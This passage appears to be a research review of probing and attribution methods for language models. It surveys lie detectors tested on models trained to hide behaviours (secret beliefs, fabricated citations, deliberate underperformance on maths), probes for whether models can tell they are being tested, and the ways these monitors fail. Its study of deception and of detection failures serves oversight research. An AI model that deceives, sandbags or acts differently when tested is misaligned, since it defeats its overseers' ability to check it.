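Safety researchers also train probes directly on a model's activations, without an SAE, to detect whether the model is lying or can tell it is being tested. These probes need so little compute that researchers can run them on the largest open models, so the evidence covers a much wider range of model sizes than for circuits or SAEs.

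### Four lie detectors on 31 models

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors on 31 open models with 2B to about 1,000B parameters. They produced the lies with instructions:

1. Ask the model a quiz question under a neutral system prompt, and keep the question only if the answer is right, which suggests that the model knows it.
2. Ask again with a system prompt that encourages honesty, and once more with one that encourages lying through pressure, role-play or a direct order.
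3. Have each detector classify the answers as honest or not.

The four detectors use different information:

- **The chain-of-thought judge** is another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro. It reads the conversation, including the reasoning the model wrote before its answer but not the system prompt, and rates its confidence that the model lied from 0 to 10. A rating of 8 or more counts as a lie.
- **The Apollo probe** learns from activations on factual statements, paired with instructions to be honest or deceptive. Its score is an average over the tokens of the answer.
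- **The Did-You-Lie probe** asks the model whether it lied in its last message and reads the activations at the "yes" or "no".
- **The unrelated-questions classifier** asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the lie. It uses only how strongly the model leans towards "yes" on each.

Cooney and colleagues trained the last three separately for each model. They set each cut-off so that the detector would flag 1% of answers to ordinary requests.

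Balanced accuracy rose with ability for all four detectors. The Spearman correlation with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general score of model ability, was between 0.41 and 0.71. The order of the detectors changed, though. These are averages, calculated from the per-model scores, for the five models with the lowest index and the five with the highest:

| Detector | Five weakest models | Five strongest models |
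|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Apollo probe | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Chain-of-thought judge | 0.69 | 0.96 |

The two orders have a rank correlation of −0.4, mostly because the judge moves from last place to first. But three of the five weakest models, Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemma 3 models, don't write out their reasoning before they answer. The judge scores 0.53 to 0.60 on those three and 0.85 or more on the other two, which are small Qwen3 models. It is best or tied for best on all the models that reason in writing. How well the judge works therefore depends on whether it has reasoning to read, and it does worse on a 70B model without written reasoning than on a 4B model with it.

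The rise with ability is also distinct from a rise with size. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 4B both have an index of 14. The newer Qwen3.5 4B has an index of 27, and the Apollo probe scores 0.89 on it, compared with 0.64 on Qwen3 4B. That gain is larger than most differences between sizes. Within the Qwen3 family, the same probe scores 0.64 at 4B, 0.74 at 8B, 0.87 at 14B and 0.74 again at 32B.

Detectors can also rank differently on two models of about the same size. On Gemma 4 31B, the unrelated-questions classifier scores 0.94 and the Did-You-Lie probe 0.68. On Qwen3.5 27B, the classifier scores 0.76 and the probe 0.93.

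### Models trained to lie

Safety researchers worry most about lies that would come from training, with no instruction to lie in the prompt. No one has a collection of naturally occurring lies of this kind, so Cooney and colleagues made 13 model organisms, which are models trained to have a hidden behaviour. One kind secretly believes that the user is a woman, another fabricates citations when asked about AI safety, and another deliberately does badly on maths questions in English. Each one mentions the behaviour in its written reasoning but denies it in its answer.

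They built all 13 from two models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, so size hardly varies. The detectors still did much worse than on prompted lies. The table gives the reported medians, and between them the scores on prompted lies for the two original models, from the appendix:

| Detector | Prompted lies, reported median | Prompted lies, Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 27B | Trained lies, median |
|---|---|---|---|
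| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.95, 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.93, 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.76, 0.80 | 0.50 |

The appendix does not support the change in ranking shown by the reported medians, in which the Did-You-Lie probe goes from worst of the three to best with no change in model size. Such a change would be a striking failure of transfer. In the appendix, the Did-You-Lie probe averages about 0.91 on the two original models, the Apollo probe 0.90 and the unrelated-questions classifier 0.78, the same order as on the trained lies. The text describes its medians as coming from the same models and does not explain the difference. The fall in accuracy is large with either set of figures.

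The Apollo probe's AUROC falls from 0.91 to 0.75 on trained lies and the Did-You-Lie probe's falls from 0.87 to 0.75, so the two probes are equally good at ranking honest and dishonest answers there. The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy is near chance because its cut-off, set on ordinary requests, is in the wrong place for these conversations. Only the unrelated-questions classifier loses most of its signal, with its AUROC falling from 0.93 to 0.62.

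*Detecting strategic deception using linear probes* introduced the Apollo probe with results from one model, Llama 3.3 70B, where its AUROC was 0.96 or higher on every test set. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found that the released code set the probe's cut-off from single tokens instead of whole answers. After they corrected this, the probe caught 73.2% of lies in a role-playing test, down from 96%.

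Unlike the lies in the quiz questions, the 13 models' lies come from training and are about the model's own behaviour. To separate these two effects, Cooney and colleagues prompted a Qwen 3.5 27B without this training to hide what it knew about the user's gender. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier scored 0.50 and 0.51, so they fail on this sort of lie even when a prompt produces it. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, so training is the likely cause of its later decline.

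### Why the judge does so well

The chain-of-thought judge had a median of 0.82 on the trained lies, far ahead of the others. Part of that lead comes from how Cooney and colleagues chose the test cases. A false denial is a lie only if the model believes otherwise, so they discarded every denial whose written reasoning showed no clear sign of that belief. Because the judge reads the same reasoning, this removed the cases that would have been hardest for it to classify.

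Suppose a judge catches 90% of lies when the reasoning reveals the model's belief and 10% when it doesn't. If the reasoning reveals the belief in 60 of 100 lies, the judge catches 54 of those and 4 of the other 40, or 58% overall. Removing those 40 lies raises the rate to 90% without any change to the judge.

Cooney and colleagues acknowledge the bias, which seems hard to avoid entirely because proving that a model believes something it denies is already a kind of lie detection. They did look for other evidence of belief, for example by asking the gender models to translate sentences into languages where verb endings depend on the speaker's gender. The models used the trained gender in 60% of such cases on Qwen 3.5 27B and 78% on Qwen 3.6 27B.

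Earlier model organisms often lacked evidence of this kind, and many used Llama 3.3 70B. Cooney and colleagues found that the ordinary version of that model confessed to hidden behaviours it had never learned on 17.5% to 20% of questions, compared with 2.5% or less for the two Qwen models. A detector that does badly on a model organism built from Llama may therefore have been scored against wrong labels. If the labels are more accurate for one model than for another, comparisons between the models are unreliable whichever probe is used.

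### More varied training data

Four months later, a different set of probes did much better on some of the same models. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 conversations from 28 sources, including games of deception, pressure to lie and false accounts of earlier tool use. They then questioned seven of the models trained to lie, all based on Qwen 3.6 27B, about hidden goals. The models denied some goals they had and some they didn't, and the probe had to distinguish the false denials from the true ones without the written reasoning.

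Their best-known probe is a small transformer that reads many layers and tokens. Its AUROC was above 0.90 on four of the seven models, 0.83 and 0.81 on the two gender models, and 0.63 on the one that does badly at maths. It scored highest, 0.997, on an eighth model, which they trained themselves. The best median score for a probe in the earlier study was 0.75.

The improvement cannot be due to size, since the models are the same. It may not all be due to the data either, because the probe design and the questions also changed. A much simpler baseline, which only compares how likely the model is to admit or deny lying when asked, had a median of 0.913 over the eight models, compared with 0.908 for the probe. So the new questions seem to bring out a good deal of the signal.

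The probe may have failed on the maths model because the model wasn't lying. The probe's AUROC rose to 0.93 after Hollinsworth and colleagues put an example of the hidden behaviour into the conversation. They take this and other tests as evidence that the model does not necessarily believe it has the goal when nothing reminds it, in which case its denial isn't a lie.

They also compared nine models of very different sizes on a task where the probe looks for steps in which an agent pursues a secret side task. Every probe did far worse on the smallest model of each family. On the larger models, four probe designs mostly scored within 0.05 of one another, so their ranking mattered little. The exception was Kimi K3, where the two designs that combine many layers and tokens scored 0.98, while the average of single-layer linear probes scored 0.89. If someone had compared the designs only on the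 other large models, the linear probe would have seemed about as good as the rest.

The wording of the follow-up question affected results more on smaller models. On Qwen3.5 2B, changing the question shifted a single probe's AUROC by up to 0.33, but from 9B upwards the shift was at most 0.06. A badly chosen question could therefore make the improvement with size look much larger than it is.

### A power law for probe error

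Isolating the effect of model size requires the same task and the same number of labelled examples for every model. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) does this for 20 base models from five families, with six datasets and up to a million labels. One dataset pairs true statements with false ones that differ in a single answer, such as whether someone served in the United States Army or the Marine Corps. The probe uses the model's activations to judge whether a statement someone else wrote is true, so it isn't detecting lies by the model.

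They define probe error as E = 1 − AUROC. With a million labels, the error follows a power law in the number of parameters N, in billions:

E(N) = A · N^(−α)

For a probe that reads all layers of Qwen2.5, A is 0.15 and α is 0.22. The smallest model, at 0.5B, has an error of 0.18, while the 72B model has one of only 0.056. A tenfold increase in model size cuts the error by about 40%.

All five families follow such a law, but with different slopes. Doubling model size multiplies the error by 0.76 in Qwen3.5 and by 0.93 in Ministral-3, so a tenfold increase cuts the error by about 60% in Qwen3.5 and 21% in Ministral-3. A slope from one family is therefore a poor forecast for another, even though the form of the trend transfers.

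With fewer labels, size seems to matter more. If D is the number of labels, then

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D·√N),

where B is 3,400 for Qwen2.5. The second term is the error that remains because the probe has seen too few examples. With 1,000 labels, the formula gives an error of 0.44 for the 0.5B model and 0.18 for the 72B model, a gap of 0.26. With a million labels the gap is 0.12. More than half of the apparent benefit of size at 1,000 labels thus comes from the small model needing more examples. Both models may still contain the information.

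Wu and Wei also provide one of the most direct tests of whether a ranking transfers to a larger model. They compared the all-layer probe with a simple linear probe that reads one layer at the last token. The simple probe is better with few labels, and the all-layer probe is better with many. They used results from models of 0.5B to 14B to predict that the all-layer probe would overtake the simple one at 9,300 labels on Qwen2.5 32B, and it did so at 9,100.

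Across 200 random combinations of model and number of labels, the method picked the better probe, or one within 0.005 of it, in 82% of cases, compared with 61% for always using the all-layer probe. When the method chose wrongly, the extra error averaged only 0.006. Here, a rule for choosing between the probes transfers better than a blanket preference for the all-layer probe, which fails partly because it ignores the number of labels.

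Each forecast is for the next larger model in the same family, which is usually two or three times as large. The test examples come from the same datasets as the training examples, which is the easiest condition for a probe.

### A decline that varied data removed

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tests a harder condition, in which the style of the text changes after the probe is trained. It uses the four sizes of Gemma 3 from 1B to 27B, and the deception again comes from system prompts. On text in the usual neutral style, probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 at every size, too close to the maximum of 1 to show a trend with size.

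The differences appeared when the same probes were tested on text in eight other styles, such as slang, poetry or pirate speech. According to a summary of *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, the average AUROC was 0.759 on the 4B model and 0.485 on the 27B model. Taken alone, this suggests that deception is harder to detect in larger models, perhaps because they hide it better.

Adding four of the styles to the training data removed the decline. On the other four styles, which the new probes had not seen, they scored 0.979 on the 4B model and 0.983 on the 27B model. The larger model therefore did contain the information, but the first probe had learned something that correlated with deception only in neutral text. Larger models may contain more of these misleading correlations for a probe to learn, though the experiment doesn't test this.

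The result comes from one model family, and the retraining covered only two of its sizes, but it shows that a falling score can come entirely from narrow training data. It also casts doubt on rising scores, since a large model might have a shortcut that works only in the test set. The probes in this study may have learned to recognise the instruction to deceive, because every deceptive example contained one.

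### Does test awareness grow with size?

If a model can tell that someone is testing it, it might behave better during the test than afterwards. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, reported that this ability follows a power law in size. Their evidence came from probes:

1. Take 203 pairs of prompts, where one of each pair suggests a test and the other ordinary use.
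2. At each layer, average the activations for each group and subtract one average from the other. The difference is the probe's direction.
3. Score 400 new prompts by how far their activations point in that direction, and compute the AUROC for separating test prompts from ordinary ones.
4. Take the layer where the AUROC is furthest from 0.5, and use that distance as the model's awareness.

One paper describes 15 models from 0.27B to 70B in four families and draws a rising curve through them, but gives no exponent or margin of error. The sizes it lists for the four families account for only ten models. Five of these are Gemma 3 models, and no other family has more than two, which is too few to test a trend within a family because a line can be drawn through any two points.

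They also left out Qwen 2.5 because its models may have seen test material during training. In their appendix, Qwen's scores do not rise with model size, so this choice removed the family with the clearest evidence against the law, although excluding a family for suspected contamination can be reasonable.

Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, repeated the procedure with Qwen included and more sizes per family. Depth in the table is the position of the best layer, from 0 at the start of the model to 1 at the end:

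| Model | Best AUROC | Depth of best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.43 |

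The smallest Llama has the highest score of all. In Gemma 2 the score falls steadily with size, and in Qwen 2.5 the rank correlation between size and score is −0.09. With 200 prompts of each kind, an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.024, so chance could explain the differences between some neighbouring Qwen models but not the fall of 0.17 in Gemma 2.

This rules out a universal law, at least for this probe and these prompts. The rising curve could still hold for the models it was based on, because the two studies share only Qwen 2.5. Manek also used Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, while Chaudhary and colleagues used Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1. The studies may also have scored the probes differently. Chaudhary and colleagues treated an AUROC of 0.3 as equal to 0.7, since a probe that is reliably wrong still separates the groups. Manek reports the highest AUROC, and if that means the highest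 raw value, it misses probes that are reliably wrong.

Manek checked whether contamination could explain the Qwen results. Given the first 60% of a test question, none of the 11 models came close to reproducing the rest, and the questions were no more predictable for any model than similar ones from the same benchmark. This makes simple memorisation unlikely, though the models' training data may have included a lot of text about AI testing in general.

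Neither study shows that the models are aware of anything in the everyday sense. When Manek asked the models directly whether a prompt came from a test, Llama 3.2 1B was right in 51% of the answers that made sense, although its probe had an AUROC of 0.873. Scores also depend on formatting. Using the same prompts on GPT-OSS 20B, Chaudhary and colleagues got a much higher score with the default chat template than with two others.

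### How the choice of layer creates a trend

The clearest pattern in Manek's results is where the best layer falls (last column). In Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, the best layer is near the end of most of the smaller models and much earlier in the largest. Manek suggests that larger models may recognise a prompt's overall context early, while smaller ones need most of their layers to work it out.

The Qwen 14B score of 0.754 seems to reflect a difference in vocabulary between the two sets of prompts more than an abstract understanding of being tested. The model has 48 layers, so the probe's depth of 0.02 is the first layer, and Manek reads the activations before that layer's attention step. If the paper describes the layer numbers correctly, no information has passed between tokens yet, so the probe can only react to which words a prompt contains, not to their order or meaning in context.

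Whatever its cause, a shift like this is a trap for anyone who reads the same layer in every model. Suppose that two models represent a property equally well, with a best AUROC of 0.80, and that the AUROC falls by 0.02 for every tenth of the model's depth between the probe and the best layer. The best layer is at a depth of 0.95 in the small model and 0.05 in the large one. The apparent effect of size then depends entirely on where the probe reads:

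| Probe reads at depth | Small model | Large model | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.62 | Decline |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 | None |
| 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.80 | Improvement |
| Best layer of each model | 0.80 | 0.80 | None |

The false decline is the more likely mistake in practice. Researchers often choose a layer on a small model, where searching takes little compute, and then keep it for the large one. Keeping the absolute layer number causes a similar problem when the two models have different numbers of layers. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* uses a fixed relative depth instead, with the probe reading the middle layer. This solves only the problem of different layer counts.

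Choosing the best layer for each model avoids the false decline but might create a false rise, because deeper models have more layers to choose from and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) probed 12 evenly spaced layers in every model, whatever its depth, and chose the layer on different data from those used for the final score. Choosing and scoring on the same data had raised accuracy by only 0.001 to 0.019, and the increase was not generally larger in deeper models. This bias is worth removing, but it is much smaller than the 0.18 drop from using a fixed layer in the example.

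The choice of layer matters less for a probe that reads many layers at once, such as the all-layer probe Wu and Wei tested. Hollinsworth and colleagues read six layers between 30% and 90% of a model's depth. That range would cover most of the best layers in Manek's smaller models but miss those at the very start of the two largest Qwen models.

Claims about the shift itself need the same care, because the best layer can depend on how "best" is defined. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) covers how concepts form across the layers of Pythia models, and several layers can qualify as the point where a concept is complete. The average relative depth of the earliest one falls as the models get larger, but it rises under two other rules for choosing among the same layers. Manek's rule of taking the layer with the highest AUROC has a similar weakness. When several layers score almost equally, a difference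 of 0.01 can move the best layer from one end of the model to the other.

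## Tracing predictions to training examples in small and large models

Training-data attribution traces a model's prediction back to individual training examples. A probe can show that the model contains some piece of information, but not which training data it came from. Attribution methods measure an example's influence by how much the prediction would change if that example had been missing from training. Finding this out by retraining would take a million retrainings for a dataset of a million examples, so researchers estimate it instead.

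### Influence functions

An influence function makes this estimate from the trained model alone. Write ℓ(z) for the loss on a training example z, z_t for a test example and n for the number of training examples. Removing z changes the loss on z_t by approximately

change = (1/n) · ∇ℓ(z_t)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z).

The gradient ∇ℓ(z) gives the direction in which the parameters move when z is removed from the training data. The Hessian H contains the second derivatives of the average training loss and measures how sharply that loss curves. The formula uses the inverse of H because removing one example can move the parameters a long way where the loss curves only slightly. The gradient at z_t converts this movement into a change in test loss.

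For example, suppose a model has one parameter θ and predicts θ for every input, with loss ½(y − θ)². Training on the values 1, 2, 3 and 6 gives their mean, θ = 3. The gradient for a value y is θ − y, and the Hessian H is 1. For a test value of 0, the loss is 4.5 and the gradient is 3.

| Value removed | Its gradient | Estimated change in test loss | Change after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | +1.50 | +2.22 |
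| 2 | 1 | +0.75 | +1.06 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | −3 | −2.25 | −2.50 |

The estimates are too small, but they rank the four values correctly, so their Spearman correlation with the retraining results is 1. With more training data, each value would matter less and the estimates would be closer to those results.

Neural networks are harder because their loss can have many minima and H may have no inverse. H also has a row and a column for every parameter, so a million parameters give it a trillion entries. Researchers therefore approximate H and usually add a small constant λ to its diagonal, a step called damping, so that they can invert it.

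### Close agreement, then fragility

In 2017, Koh and Liang applied influence functions to a convolutional network with only about 2,600 parameters and found that the estimates closely matched the results of retraining. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) describe this network as one of the few deep networks where the method had been shown to work, and they tested how far the result extended.

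They began with tiny networks trained on Iris, a dataset of flower measurements, because they could compute H exactly. For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it.

The correlation was also lower in larger networks. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units without changing its depth lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and it also fell considerably in a network eight layers deep. The loss curved more sharply in deeper networks, which makes an estimate based on small changes less accurate.

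The width experiment isolates the effect of size unusually well, but it is small. Each correlation covers one test flower and the most influential sixth of the training flowers, at most 25 of the 150 in the dataset. Chance could explain part of the drop, although the correlation fell consistently as the network widened. Leaving out weight decay lowered the correlation more than making the network six times as wide.

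Basu and colleagues also studied larger networks, up to ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They found that even the results of retraining these networks could be noisy, partly because of how the model trained and converged. A low correlation on such a network could therefore come from error in the estimate or from noise in the retraining.

### A different quantity from retraining

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) replied that influence functions approximate something other than retraining. They call it the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). To compute it for a removed example z, one starts from the trained parameters θˢ and looks for new parameters θ that minimise

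(1/n) · Σ D(new outputs, old outputs) − (1/n) · ℓ(z) + (λ/2) · ‖θ − θˢ‖².

The first term keeps the model's outputs on the training data close to their original values, with D measuring the difference. The second rewards a higher loss on z, and the third keeps the parameters close to their old values. Bae and colleagues prove that the solution to a linearised version of this problem is exactly the influence estimate with damping λ and the Gauss-Newton Hessian, a common approximation to H.

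In the one-parameter example with λ = 0, the PBRF for removing the value 6 is θ = 2, the same as retraining. The two can differ in a network that has many minima or stopped training before it reached one. An influence estimate can then be accurate for the PBRF and still correlate poorly with retraining, so the fragility result doesn't prove that the calculation went wrong. But such an estimate is still a poor guide to what the model would have done without certain data. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) re-examined the validation procedures because the cause of the fragility was still unclear.

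### Language models up to 52B

A cheaper check than removing examples one at a time is to remove random groups of them. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) works like this:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data and train a model on each.
2. Predict each model's loss on a test example by adding up the attribution scores of the training examples in its subset.
3. Compute the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual losses, and average it over test examples.

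*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) points out that even this takes hundreds of retrainings. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) puts the compute needed to train one 8B language model at about 8 × 10²¹ operations, so a hundred retrainings would take about 8 × 10²³.

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) therefore checked their estimates against the PBRF instead of retraining. Across language models with 810M, 6.4B, 22B and 52B parameters, they found that the patterns of influence changed significantly with size. The most influential passages for the smallest model often shared words with the text being explained. For the largest model, they were more often related in theme, and text in one language had more influence on predictions in another.

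These changes are consistent with larger models generalising more abstractly. But the estimates weren't checked by retraining models of these sizes, so some of the change could come from differences in how accurate the estimates are for each model.

### Small models as stand-ins

Khaddaj and colleagues tested whether a small model can replace a large one in attribution, which would save a lot of compute. They estimate that scoring 80 million texts for a 760M-parameter language model takes almost 38 times as much compute as training the model.

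First they asked whether training data affects small and large models in the same way. They trained language models with 40M to 760M parameters on ten datasets. Six came from single sources, such as Wikipedia or scientific papers, and selection algorithms produced the other four. For each of six test sets, they correlated the small models' losses with the large models' losses across the ten training sets.

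The larger models also trained on more text, so compute grows roughly with the square of model size. The 57M model has 13 times fewer parameters than the 760M model and used 175 times less compute, but its losses still correlated highly with the larger model's. (The appendix, describing what appears to be the same comparison, lists the small model as 82M, with 85 times less compute.) The smallest model, at about 40M, used 370 times less compute than the 760M model. Its losses correlated highly on four test sets but less well on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two collections of factual questions. Khaddaj and colleagues plot these correlations but don't list the values.

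Small models were useful even on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how a passage continues. They did no better than guessing, but their losses still tracked the large model's. The losses agreed closely on most individual HellaSwag questions and less closely on SQuAD questions.

Ten datasets this different make an easy test, because switching from Wikipedia to computer documentation affects a model far more than removing a few examples. Khaddaj and colleagues studied attribution to single examples in image classifiers. They trained ResNet-18 networks with layers of different widths and scored the training images with TRAK, which treats a trained network as linear in its parameters. They then tested how well each network's scores predicted the largest network's losses after retraining.

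On ImageNet, the LDS fell only about 10%, from 0.21 with the largest network's own scores to 0.19 with the worst stand-in, although some stand-ins were almost a thousand times smaller. On CIFAR-10, it dropped sharply only for stand-ins more than a thousand times smaller. Since only the width varied, this is strong evidence that size mattered little for this method. But an LDS of 0.21 is low, and Khaddaj and colleagues caution that a better method might depend more on model size.

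They did not measure LDS for language models. The closest experiment used TRAK scores from stand-in models of 125M to 760M parameters to choose training text for a 760M model. All the stand-ins beat random selection, but the benefit began to shrink once a stand-in used about four times less compute than the large model. That gap is far smaller than the 175-fold gap in the comparison of whole datasets. A small language model is therefore a reasonable guide to which sources of text will help a large one, but there is much less support for using it to identify the individual documents behind a large model's answer.

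### Following every training step

Earlier methods are weak largely because of their approximations. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids the inverse of H by working backwards through every training update. At each step, it computes how giving an example slightly more or less weight would have changed the final loss. It also fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data, so it predicts how one particular run would have turned out, not the average of many runs.

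With a random 1% of the training data removed, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96 on ResNet-9, a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The better of the two earlier methods, TRAK and EK-FAC (which approximates H one layer at a time), scored 0.25. On Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the earlier methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also scored far higher than they did on GPT-2, so the same method did best on a small image classifier and two language models.

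*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) reports a slightly lower score for MAGIC on ResNet-9, 0.91 with 1% of the data removed and 0.78 with 5%. MAGIC predicts the effect of removing data with a linear approximation, which becomes less accurate as more data is removed. Explaining each test example also takes three to five times as much compute as training the model.

The Gemma result covers fine-tuning, which is much shorter than full training and in this case adjusted only a small set of added parameters. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied MAGIC to a much smaller language model, with 86M parameters, trained from scratch on web text and arithmetic. The calculation failed over the full 30,518 steps because the gradient grew by 0.4–0.5% with each step backward through training. That multiplies it by roughly 10⁵⁹ over the whole run, far beyond the limit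 of about 10³⁸ for ordinary 32-bit numbers. Capping the gradient prevented the overflow, but the predictions were still close to chance, with an LDS of 0.22 and 0.17 in two runs.

MAGIC worked well over short stretches of training, with an LDS of 0.99 over 25 steps of the 86M model and 0.86 to 0.99 over four stretches of 100 steps in a 152M model. A 400-step stretch of the 86M model scored −0.08, but it also used smaller batches, so Lee and colleagues can't say how much of the drop comes from its length. MAGIC succeeded on a short run of a 2B model but failed on this long run of an 86M one, so success on a small model doesn't guarantee success on a large one with a different training schedule.

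Even a good ranking of training examples may hold for only one training run. Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in runs that differed in random seed, batch size or optimiser, and the rankings correlated at −0.01 to 0.09. If changing the seed alone can reorder the examples this much, a small model is unlikely to identify the individual examples that mattered most in a particular large model.

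Patterns across kinds of data were more stable. Across runs, worked arithmetic examples and simple facts such as "412 + 6 = 418" made up more than twice their expected share of the most influential blocks. But they were equally common among the most helpful and the most harmful blocks, so it was unclear from the scores alone whether the model needed them. Deleting whole kinds of data made this clearer. Without worked examples, the 152M model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after the same amount of data was deleted at random.

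### Rankings of attribution methods on language models

Retraining checks are feasible on larger models if the training run is very short. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained three language models for 16 updates on 512 short pieces of Wikipedia text. They repeated each run 50 times, leaving out a different piece each time, and correlated every method's scores with the resulting changes in loss.

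| Method | GPT-2 (124M) | Qwen2.5 (1.5B) | OLMo-3 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, full | 0.845 | – | – |
| MAGIC | 0.833 | – | – |
| SOURCE | 0.773 | 0.275 | – |
| AdamW-influence, 8,192 values per layer | 0.762 | 0.639 | 0.633 |
| EK-FAC, compressed | 0.699 | 0.420 | 0.303 |
| AdamW-influence, 512 values per layer | 0.680 | 0.526 | 0.437 |
| EK-FAC, full | 0.664 | 0.434 | 0.402 |
| TrackStar | 0.523 | 0.332 | 0.374 |

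AdamW-influence follows the training run and accounts for the optimiser. SOURCE approximates the run by dividing it into a few segments, and TrackStar compares compressed gradients from the trained model.

Five methods ran on all three models. The same one scored best on each model, but the order of the others changed. The rank correlation between GPT-2 and OLMo is 0.4, mainly because compressed EK-FAC fell from second to last. SOURCE changed even more, from best on GPT-2 to worst on Qwen among the methods that ran on both. Small gaps in the table mean little, since a second implementation of full EK-FAC scored 0.681 on GPT-2 instead of 0.664, but SOURCE's fall is far larger than that difference.

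The five methods that ran on all three models score lower on the two larger ones than on GPT-2, but the models come from different families, with one training run each. The compressed methods also keep the same number of values per layer at every model size, so they keep a smaller share of a larger layer. The two best methods on GPT-2 ran out of memory on both larger models, so whether they would still lead there is untested.

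EK-FAC's score also depends heavily on the test. It does reasonably well on GPT-2 here, while the earlier methods in Ilyas and Engstrom's tests mostly had an LDS below 0.4. Methods can therefore rank differently on an image classifier and a language model because the test changed.

Jiao and colleagues avoid retraining in their main rankings by testing methods on practical tasks. In one, a method has to find the training texts that support a fact in the model's output. They changed names in the texts, for example from Microsoft to Google, so that matching words would not be enough. The table gives the share of supporting texts among each method's top 50:

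| Method | Pythia 1B | Llama-3.2 1B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity (cosine) | 0.493 | 0.584 | 0.626 |
| LESS | 0.500 | 0.573 | 0.491 |
| Similarity of activations | 0.376 | 0.552 | 0.625 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.466 | 0.465 | 0.226 |
| Keyword search | 0.305 | 0.236 | 0.313 |

LESS also uses the cosine between gradients, but first adjusts them for the optimiser. The rankings on the two Llama models correlate at 0.8, as do those on the two 1B models, so an eightfold change in size changed the rankings no more than a change of model family did. The dot product still ranked below plain keyword search on the 8B model, possibly because a few texts with very large gradients dominated its ranking of texts.

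In a second task, the methods had to find fewer than 100 unsafe conversations among 10,000 harmless ones. The four methods that ran on all three models ranked in the same order on both Llama models. Activation similarity scored highest, with a nearly perfect 0.989 on the 8B model. That method only looks for training texts that resemble known unsafe ones, and its score fell to 0.585 when Jiao and colleagues added safe refusals written in a similar style. A method can therefore score well on this task by finding similar texts, whether or not those texts influenced the model.
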